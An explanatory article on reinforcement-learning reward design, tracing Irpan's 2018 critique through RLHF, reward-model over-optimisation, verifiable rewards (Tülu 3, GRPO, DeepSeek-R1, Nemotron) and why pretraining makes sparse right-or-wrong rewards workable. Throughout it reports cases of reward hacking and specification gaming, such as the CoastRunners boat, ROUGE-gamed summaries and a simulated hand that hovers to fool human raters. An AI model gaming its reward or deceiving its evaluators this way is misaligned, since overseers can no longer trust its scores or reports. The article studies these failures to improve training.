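# Verifiable rewards and the problem of writing reward functions

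## Why were reward functions said to be hard to write?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a rule scores the result, and training adjusts the program so that later results score higher. Somebody has to write this rule, which is called the reward function. Around 2018, critics of deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks in this way, complained that it is hard to write a reward function that captures what its designer wants. Since late 2024, developers have trained language models on rewards from automatic checks, such as comparing an answer with the known solution of a maths problem or running code against tests. The earlier complaint had several parts, and whether these checks resolve it depends on what those parts were.

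### One task and its vocabulary

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on a second one. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, set a simulated arm this task at DeepMind. Twenty times a second the arm's controller read the joint angles and the positions of the bricks, and set the speed of each joint. A rule that turns what a system observes into what it does next is a policy. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and it starts out making more or less random movements. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward,

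J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, E stands for the average over many attempts, and γ, the discount factor, is a number usually just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The designer's wishes enter this formula only through the rewards. The rewards also add up, so a small one that arrives at every step can outweigh a large one that arrives once.

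The simplest reward for stacking is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, meaning the arm gets nothing until the whole task succeeds. A shaped reward adds terms for partial progress, such as moving the fingers towards the brick or lifting it. These terms are proxies, measurable quantities that the designer rewards in place of what she wants. One version of the Lego reward used the height of the brick's bottom face as a proxy for having picked the brick up. The policy learned to tip the brick over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the brick. When a policy earns more reward without doing what the designer wanted, researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming.

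### Irpan's argument

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) draws on his experience as a robotics researcher at Google Brain and lists reward design among several problems with the field. He argues that a reward function must capture exactly what the designer wants, because training tends to overfit to whatever the function measures. He says that making a reward function is not that difficult, but that it is hard to make one that encourages the right behaviour and that a policy can still learn from. A sparse reward is often easy to state but impossible to learn from, and shaping the reward to make learning easier may teach the policy the wrong thing.

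In his essay, Irpan sets three requirements for a reward. It must be faithful, meaning that it scores behaviour as the designer would. It must be learnable, meaning that a policy that begins with no competence collects reward often enough to learn from it. And it must be ungameable, meaning that the score still tracks the designer's wishes after training has searched hard for ways to raise it. "Learnable" and "ungameable" are Irpan's words, and "faithful" is shorthand for his premise.

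A perfectly faithful reward could not be gamed. But a designer can check a reward only against behaviour that she has seen or thought of, and training also explores other behaviour. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer algorithm would miss. An error in the reward can therefore remain harmless until the algorithm improves.

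Irpan's best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers at the company trained a policy on the score, assuming that a policy that scored well would also race well. The boat ended up circling in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

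Irpan admits that the CoastRunners example annoyed him at first because he found the point so obvious. It conflicts a little with his remark that Atari games are a good benchmark because the goal in every one is to maximise the score, so researchers never have to worry about defining a reward. CoastRunners also has a score, which was a faithful reward for anybody who wanted points but not for anybody who wanted a finished race. Krakovna and colleagues similarly say that a loophole does not matter to a researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise the reward it is given. Nobody can tell from a reward function alone whether it is faithful, because that depends on what it is meant to achieve.

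The text summariser in Irpan's essay had a more respectable reward, ROUGE, a standard automatic score that measures how much wording a machine-written summary shares with a human-written one. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, first trained a network to imitate human summaries of news articles word by word, then continued with reinforcement learning, using ROUGE as the reward. For each article, the network produced one summary by sampling from its predictions and another by always taking the most likely next word. Training made the sampled summary more probable if it scored higher than the other and less probable if it scored lower. They also trained a model that combined this objective with imitation. For 100 articles, five human raters scored each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

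| Training | ROUGE-1 (shared single words) | ROUGE-L (shared word order, the reward) | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores, including the 41.16 reported in the paper's abstract, was the one that people found hardest to read. Its summary of a Formula 1 report scored 50, against 41.58 for the imitation model, but trailed off into fragments such as "In 11 races. . The race." The team had also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, which produced summaries that ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly. Mixing imitation back in lowered ROUGE-L by about two points but repaired the prose.

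Overlap with a human summary may be a fair sign of quality among texts that people, or imitators of people, have written. Once the network is trained to increase the overlap itself, it produces texts outside that range, and overlap no longer indicates quality. Ungameability should therefore be treated separately from faithfulness.

### What shaping gained and lost in the Lego task

Designers accept proxies because without them a policy may learn nothing. Popov and colleagues first tried the sparse reward on the full stacking task, and the policy made no progress, because an arm that moves at random will almost never grasp one brick and set it on another. They then added a reward of 0.25 for lifting the brick at least 3 centimetres, and the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. Another 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick sped up the grasping, but the arm learned nothing more.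 It learned the full task only after the team added two terms that rose smoothly, one as the fingers approached the first brick and one as the held brick approached the second.

The extra terms caused new failures. In one case, the policy learned a grip that earned the grasping reward but was unsuitable for stacking. In another, the arm would not stack the brick because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. The tipped brick was a third failure, which Popov and colleagues trace to a wrong reference point in the calculation of the grasping reward. None of this behaviour would have earned anything under the sparse reward. The extra terms made the task easier to learn but made the reward less faithful to it. Irpan guessed from the number of terms and coefficients in one of the final functions that it had taken "a lot" of time to design.

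There is a form of shaping that avoids part of this cost. Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based, a condition that goes back to work by Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), roughly a guess at how promising that state is, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

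Without discounting (γ = 1), the extra rewards along any path add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, so a boat that circles back to where it began gains no extra reward overall. The Lego terms lacked this property, since an arm that kept holding the brick kept collecting reward. Potential-based shaping guarantees only that the extra rewards don't change which policy is best. The designer still has to think of a useful Φ, and training may still fail to find the best policy.

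Popov and colleagues also found a way to keep the sparse reward. They let a controller that could already do the task run for a random number of steps, then had the learning policy take over, so some attempts began just before success. With these starting points, the arm learned the task from the plain reward of 1 for stacked bricks within a million steps, less than an hour of practice on 16 simulated robots. A cruder version, in which some attempts began with the brick already in the gripper, was not enough for the arm to learn from the sparse reward. Whether a policy can learn from a reward therefore depends on where the policy starts as well as on the reward. The method requires a controller or human demonstrator that can already do the task.

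### Failures with a good reward

Irpan thought reward hacking was the exception. In his experience, training more often got stuck in a poor local optimum, a policy that small changes only make worse although a much better one exists. His example is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose reward is its forward speed. In one run, the robot learned to travel on its back. Irpan guessed that it first learned to fall forward, which earned more reward than standing still, and then to use a burst of force to turn the fall into a flip, which earned a little more. By then, he suggested, it was easier to learn to slide along upside down than to get up and run. Chance plays a large part in such outcomes. When he trained a policy to balance a pendulum, with a reward that rose steadily as the pendulum neared the vertical, three of ten runs failed, although the runs differed only in their random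 seed.

A policy that hacks its reward and one that gets stuck can look equally silly on video, but the first earns a high reward and the second earns less than it could.

Irpan gives no count to support his ranking. Booth, Knox and colleagues later asked 24 practitioners about the last reward function they had designed (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023). Seven had seen the policy exploit a loophole. Thirteen had changed the reward because performance leveled off too low, and eleven had changed the algorithm or its settings for the same reason (respondents could tick several answers). These results agree with Irpan's ranking, though the sample is small and the survey would miss loopholes that nobody noticed.

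### How well do experts write rewards?

In the same survey, 22 of the 24 practitioners said they had refined their reward by trial and error. Booth and colleagues studied the effects of this habit in a toy world called Hungry Thirsty. An agent lives on a small grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The sparse version gives 1 for a step without hunger and 0 otherwise, which matches the aim exactly.

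In the first half of the study, the team trained policies on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how well the resulting policies met the aim. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which sets how far each experience shifts the policy, and ranked the functions again. If a reward function's quality did not depend on these settings, the rankings should agree. The correlation between them lay between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the team changed the learning algorithm, using 107 functions that people had written, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One of these functions produced a mean total score of 232,055 with an algorithm called DDQN and 107 with another called A2C. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, because a designer who tunes a reward by watching one algorithm learn ends up with a reward that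 suits that algorithm.

For the second half they gave 30 people from four American research universities an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Most were doctoral students, and all had used or studied reinforcement learning. The results were poor:

- 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy, in at least one layout of the grid, was not the best policy for the task.
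- Among the 22 who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted. With a standard algorithm, a function that they had tried and dropped did clearly better than their final choice.
- 97 per cent shaped the reward, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the sparse one.

The most common mistake was to rank the four states by how desirable they seemed and forget that rewards accumulate. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible, because the agent keeps collecting 0.3 there and walking to the food risks the −1. Another participant explained this danger aloud and still submitted a function that gave 0.5 for being hungry but not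 thirsty, which failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

These results call for some caution because they come from one toy task, done by students under a time limit. The task was also unusually easy in one respect, because its aim could be stated exactly in one line. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings specifying the true measure of success is itself hard. Published reward functions for serious applications do not look much better. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues ran eight simple sanity checks on reward functions from earlier self-driving research and found flaws in nearly all of them.

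Booth and colleagues suggest that practitioners define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the algorithm that helps it learn. The first definition only has to represent the problem faithfully, and anyone can use it to judge the results of training with the second.

### Where it worked, and two ways out

Irpan also asked what the successes of deep reinforcement learning had in common, and came up with five conditions. None is strictly required, but each helps:

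- Experience is cheap and nearly unlimited.
- Researchers have simplified the problem.
- The policy can play against itself.
- There is a clean way to define a "learnable, ungameable reward".
- If the reward has to be shaped, it is at least rich, with frequent feedback soon after each action.

Irpan's examples of a clean reward are two-player games, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and neural architecture search. In the latter, a policy designs neural networks, and its reward is the accuracy of each trained network on data held back from training. The researchers care about that accuracy, and even a gain of one percentage point registers in the reward. Irpan thinks this helps explain why training about 12,800 networks was enough. In both examples a program computes the reward from the outcome, and nobody has to describe good play or good design. He had no advice on how to tell in advance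 whether a reward will be learnable, except to try it.

One future he found plausible was to use reinforcement learning only as a fine-tuning step, after some other method has produced a competent policy, as the first version of the Go program AlphaGo did. In *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, published in The Gradient the same year, Andrey Kurenkov made the related argument that the flaw was starting from nothing. He compared the usual method to learning a board game from wins and losses alone when a friend could have explained the aim. Starting with a competent policy can make it possible to learn from a sparse reward, as it did for the Lego arm, but it does not ensure that the reward measures what its designer wants. The summariser already worked before training on ROUGE made it worse.

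The other was to learn the reward function from human demonstrations or ratings, and Irpan cites a result in which a reward learned from ratings was easier to train on than the original handwritten one. Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had since tackled most of Irpan's problems. He lists methods that need less data, escape bad local optima more often and generalise to unseen settings, and he too suggests learning from preferences when no reward function exists. He says the field "works" if training reliably finds good solutions, whereas earlier its success had depended on the random seed. He may well have been right by that standard, but it measures only learnability, so a boat that reliably finds the lagoon would meet it. On the same blog, Mannor argued in *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?* that most of the effort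 and ingenuity goes into defining the problem, and he saw no sign so far that the pessimists were wrong.

Agents can also game learned rewards. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand trained on human judgements of whether it had grasped an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the person watching.

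## How does a verifiable reward work, and what did it replace?

Irpan thought designers might avoid the difficulty of writing a reward function by learning one from people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had already shown how to do this for behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily put into numbers, such as a backflip. Developers of language models adopted the method, then found that it fails under heavy training. Verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the outcome, have since replaced it for some tasks.

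### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers. It gives each moment of a clip a number, and the numbers add up to a score for the clip. If two clips score R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

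P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If two clips have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50 per cent chance that a person will prefer the first, and if the first clip leads by one point, the chance is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices as well as possible. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the model's scores, and people compare new clips as the policy's behaviour changes.

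With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as the existing handwritten rewards. Atari games were harder, and in Qbert the policy trained on human choices never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues put the labour cost of about 5,000 comparisons at $36, based on the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

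When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some policies for Pong, a table-tennis game, learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played the same rally endlessly. The early clips contained too little good play for the reward model to learn all of the true reward. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

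With language models, people compare two responses to the same prompt. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured how far training can push a reward model before the results get worse. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of human labellers to compare 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those comparisons, and then trained the policy on the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, which Gao and colleagues call over-optimisation.

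They plotted the scores against how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ],

where x is a prompt, y is a response sampled from the policy π, and π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to that response. π_ref is the reference model, here the model before training. The divergence is zero if the two models agree, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference model would rarely have produced. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under reinforcement learning roughly followed

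R(d) = d(a − b log d),

with a and b fitted to the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a smaller b allows more training before quality drops. Larger reward models had a smaller b. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

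Random error alone would not easily explain the fall in quality. If the learned score is true quality plus independent noise, training selects partly for outputs whose noise happens to be high, so quality rises more slowly than the score. But Gao and colleagues prove that quality still rises if it is normally distributed and the noise is either normal or bounded. Quality fell in their experiment, so the noise must have broken those assumptions or the reward model must have had errors of another kind. Paulus and colleagues' summariser had failed in a similar way.

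A common precaution is to subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward. In these experiments the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Their gold standard was also a model, so the exact curves may not hold for human judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Rafailov and colleagues later found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a reward model. Removing the reward model is therefore not enough to prevent the decline if the policy still learns from a limited set of preferences.

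### A program in place of the reward model

In *Tülu 3*, published in November 2024, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues kept the RLHF procedure but replaced the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks the response and decides whether it earns reward. They named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. They acknowledge that others had already rewarded correct maths answers or trained models on the results of running code. The Tülu team, based mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, made RLVR the last stage in training a general-purpose assistant, after the model had learned to imitate good responses and to favour preferred ones.

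Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy receives a prompt and samples a response.
2. A deterministic program, which always gives the same verdict on the same response, checks whether it is correct.
3. A correct response earns a fixed reward, and any other response earns 0.
4. An update makes rewarded responses more probable, while a penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the model it started as.

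The objective is to find the parameters θ that maximise

E[ v(x, y) − β KL(π_θ(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x)) ].

Here π_θ is the policy, x is a prompt and y is the response it samples. The verifier's reward v(x, y) is α if the response is correct and 0 if not, and Lambert and colleagues set α to 10. The reference model π_ref is the model before this stage, β sets how heavily divergence from it is penalized, and E is the average over prompts and responses. With β at 0.05, the value for the final 8-billion-parameter model, going from always wrong to always right on a prompt adds 10 to the objective, and a divergence of 200 subtracts the same amount. The policy can therefore change a good deal if the change brings correct answers.

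The full reward also included a penalty of 10 for a response that reached the length limit without ending. Lambert and colleagues updated the model with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network, the value model, to estimate how much reward a partly written response will receive. They got the best results by starting the value model from a reward model trained on preferences. They also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward, but the verifiable reward worked better alone.

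They trained on about 30,000 prompts, half of them maths problems and half instructions with checkable constraints. The scores before and after this stage were:

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
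| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of twelve tests | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

These gains are modest. The team chose which saved version of the 8B model to release based on its MATH and IFEval results, so the gains on those two tests may be slightly overstated. A larger, 405-billion-parameter model improved more on MATH, from 59.9 to 67.3.

Over-optimisation still occurred with verifiable rewards. Models that drifted further from their starting point usually had lower average scores across all tests. Some 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K but did worse on other tests. A maths checker can judge every answer correctly without measuring anything else people want from an assistant.

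### Three verifiers

A maths verifier first finds the final answer in the model's response. For GSM8K, Lambert and colleagues took the last number in the response and compared it with the answer key. Other developers tell the model to put its final answer in a box so that the program can find it. The verifier then checks whether the answer is equivalent to the reference. Exact comparison works for whole numbers, but it would reject 0.5 when the reference is 1/2, or x² + 3x when the reference is x(x + 3). An algebra library such as SymPy can parse both expressions and compare them, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when selecting training examples for the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The verifier does not check the reasoning that led to the answer. DeepSeek left proofs out of its training problems because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

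A unit-test runner feeds prepared inputs to a program that the model has written and compares the outputs with the expected ones. It may also set a time limit. For competition problems, DeepSeek's tests checked both correctness and speed, and the model could not see them. The sites from which DeepSeek took 7,655 of its problems do not publish their tests, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs. It threw out any test case that known correct solutions failed, then picked sets of cases that exposed known faulty solutions.

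A checker for formatting instructions needs no answer key. The Tülu team combined ordinary requests with constraints from a published list and wrote a function to check each kind of constraint. If a prompt asks for a summary in exactly three paragraphs without commas, the function counts paragraphs and looks for commas. It would pass three comma-free paragraphs of nonsense, so the reward accurately reflects whether the response obeys the constraints, but not whether it is a summary. All three kinds of verifier can also make mistakes within their narrow tasks.

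### One update worked through

PPO's value model is usually about as large as the policy, which makes training expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average of the group. If answer i earns rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

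where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread.

Suppose two answers in a group of eight are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. A correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update raises the probability of the two correct answers and lowers that of the six wrong ones. A reward of 10 for a correct answer instead of 1 would give the same advantages, because the mean and standard deviation would also be ten times larger.

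Rare outcomes count for more. If only one answer in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65. If seven are correct, each gets only +0.38, and the single wrong answer gets −2.65. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage, so if a correct answer contains a mistaken step, that step is reinforced along with the good ones.

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group. The formula would also divide zero by zero. *AgentMath* (2025) avoids this by adding a small constant to the standard deviation, which makes every advantage zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, about 92 per cent of groups of eight will contain no correct answer,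 so a verifiable reward can be as sparse as the original Lego reward.

The full objective, for a group of G answers, is

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ].

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. If ε is 0.2, a correct answer brings no further gain once it is 20 per cent more probable, which stops one batch of answers from changing the policy too much.

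GRPO does not require a verifiable reward. In the experiments that introduced it, a learned reward model scored the answers, and that model was trained on rule-based judgements of whether answers were correct. *DeepSeekMath* presents GRPO's comparison of answers within a group as a natural fit for reward models, since they are also trained on comparisons.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek combined GRPO with automatic checks on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1*, released in January 2025 and later published in *Nature*, describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions and 16 answers to each question.

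R1-Zero's reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward came from matching answers to reference answers or running code against tests. The format reward went to responses that put their reasoning between specified tags, which made it easy to separate from the answer. DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks because it had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have required more computing and complicated the process. The concern about reward hacking fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a learned score becomes less trustworthy as training moves the policy further from its starting point.

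During training, the share of problems R1-Zero solved in a single attempt on the 2024 AIME, an American competition whose answers are all numbers, rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the share to 86.7 per cent. Both final scores are well above the average for human competitors. The exam suits the method because its scores, like the training reward, are based on the final answer.

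R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, faults that its reward did not penalise. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of more readable examples. It then added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the results more readable. It was another hand-written proxy for something the main reward left out.

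In R1, DeepSeek also went back to using learned reward models for requests such as creative writing, where no program could check the result. One model scored helpfulness and was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses that another language model had compared. A second scored safety and was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used these general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

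That final stage raised R1's AIME score only from 78.1 to 79.8 per cent, but raised its score on ArenaHard, which compares a model's responses with another model's, from 75.6 to 92.3. Some of this gain may come from the reward's resemblance to the test, since DeepSeek used ArenaHard's prompt format to produce the helpfulness comparisons. DeepSeek says that reliable rewards are difficult to build for tasks such as writing, and that extending pure reinforcement learning to such tasks remains an open challenge.

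### What newer recipes have changed

*ReSyn* (2026) still describes the same basic loop, in which a verifier returns 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, sometimes with a format reward added. Some work has weakened or dropped the KL penalty, which RLHF normally used to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. DeepSeek had already weakened it for R1-Zero by setting β to 0.001 and replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* omit it to encourage exploration, but without it, errors in the verifier can have more effect on the final policy.

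Some other changes alter GRPO's arithmetic. The original version divides an answer's contribution by its length, so each token of a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than each token of a short one. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) describes a proposal by Liu and colleagues to remove this division and the division by the standard deviation. It also describes a reward that is higher for shorter correct solutions, which brings back a form of shaping. *Reasoning Curriculum*, by contrast, drops even the format reward and rewards only correctness.

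The range of tasks has grown most. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained a model with 120 billion parameters, of which about 12 billion are active at a time, in three stages of reinforcement learning:

| Stage | Tasks | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | Maths, code, science, puzzles, instructions, safety, long documents, tool use | Mostly task-specific verifiers, with a learned reward model as well |
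| Software engineering | Fixing issues in code repositories | The repository's tests, pass or fail |
| RLHF | Instruction following and general interaction | A learned reward model |

The RLVR stage covered 37 datasets in 21 environments. Each environment consists of a task, a setting in which the model attempts it and a verifier. Some extend the checks of 2024, such as one where a program verifies formal mathematical proofs. Others are further from a simple right-or-wrong check. One instruction-following environment bases the reward on a rubric, a list of criteria fixed in advance. On a small share of prompts, the reward also depends on how many tokens the response used. For some tasks that involve many actions, such as web search, NVIDIA took examples of expert behaviour and rewarded the model for choosing a similar action at selected points. This gives feedback before the task is finished,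 but it rewards the model for acting like an expert rather than for the outcome.

NVIDIA used 256 prompts per step, with 16 responses per prompt, and a version of GRPO that runs generation and training at the same time on separate processors. It removed prompts that the model already answered correctly every time. It also found that training in all the environments together gave stable gains, while training in only one led to severe losses on other tests. The Tülu team had seen milder losses, when runs that did best on GSM8K or IFEval lowered the overall average.

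The result for single environments may depend on the training method. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), researchers trained a later model separately on each of five datasets, updating only a small add-on to the network and using no KL penalty. Training on single requests with complex constraints raised the score on a test of longer conversations by 8.3 points. The paper calls reinforcement learning on "verifiable or rubric-graded rewards" a standard stage of training, a broader description than the deterministic check of 2024.

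Human preferences are still used in training too. NVIDIA used a learned reward model throughout Nemotron 3 Super's RLVR stage and in the separate RLHF stage at the end. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses the name RLVR for a single stage that includes chat and safety as well as maths and code. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a joint RLVR and RLHF stage, in which the training system sends each response to a verifier or a reward model, depending on the environment it came from.

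## Did the reward or the pretrained model make right-or-wrong feedback enough?

The Lego arm learned nothing from a reward of 1 for stacked bricks, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned competition maths from a reward that gave hardly more information. The main difference is that the arm started with random movements, while R1-Zero started from a model pretrained to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, which could already solve some AIME problems.

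Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why reinforcement learning for language depends so heavily on the pretrained model. A program can learn Go or an Atari game from scratch because it has relatively few moves to choose from, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write 10⁵⁰⁰ different 100-token responses. Almost all of them are gibberish, and a policy that chose among them with equal probability would never earn a reward. Pretraining makes sensible responses far more likely, which is why Irpan's idea of reinforcement learning as a fine-tuning step suits language models so well. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, adds that this kind of training seems to have become viable only with the leading models of about 2024, so earlier models were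 probably not good enough to start from.

### How often a group of answers teaches anything

GRPO learns from a group of answers only if some are right and some are wrong. Let p be the policy's pass rate on a problem, the share of its attempts that are correct. Eight independent attempts are all right with probability p⁸ and all wrong with probability (1 − p)⁸, so the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

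| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group, 8 attempts | Chance of a mixed group, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.99 | 0.99997 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000008 | 0.000016 |

At a pass rate of one in a million, it would take about 125,000 groups of eight to get a mixed one, with both right and wrong answers. Doubling the group size only halves that number. The formula is also symmetrical, so a problem the policy solves 99 times in 100 is as unhelpful as one it solves once in 100.

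Yue and colleagues report that before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was right in 9.9 per cent of its attempts at 2,000 olympiad-level training problems. If every problem had that pass rate, more than half the groups would contain both right and wrong answers. But pass rates varied widely. The model failed to solve about a third of the problems even once in 256 attempts, and it would have learned next to nothing from those.

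### Choosing problems of the right difficulty

Developers therefore select problems to keep the pass rate in a useful range, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Super. An algorithm called DAPO does this during training by discarding every group whose answers all earned the same reward, as *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes. Generating the discarded answers still takes computing time. Yue and colleagues found that DAPO needed roughly three to six times as many samples per batch as other algorithms. It ended with a slightly higher pass rate than most of them.

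Selecting the problems is itself a design task. Pass rates rise as the policy improves, so problems that suit it at the start become too easy. A pass rate of zero may mean that the problem is too hard or that its answer key is wrong, and the designer can't tell which from the pass rate alone. Dropping all such problems saves computing but also removes those from which the policy had most to learn. Popov and colleagues faced a similar choice when they started some of the Lego arm's attempts close to success. Designers of RLVR still have to arrange the problems so that the policy can sometimes succeed completely, though they don't have to write reward terms for partial progress.

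When a pretrained model rarely solves the problems it is given, the old difficulty of sparse rewards returns. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in maths, on newly generated calculation problems. With right-or-wrong feedback, the model rarely earned a reward and training became unstable, so the paper switched to a graded reward, which is a form of shaping.

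### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Pretraining may explain more than how training gets started. Yue and colleagues asked whether RLVR teaches a model to solve problems that it could not solve before. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

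pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With k = 1 this is the ordinary pass rate. With k = 256 it indicates whether the model can solve the problem at all within a realistic budget.

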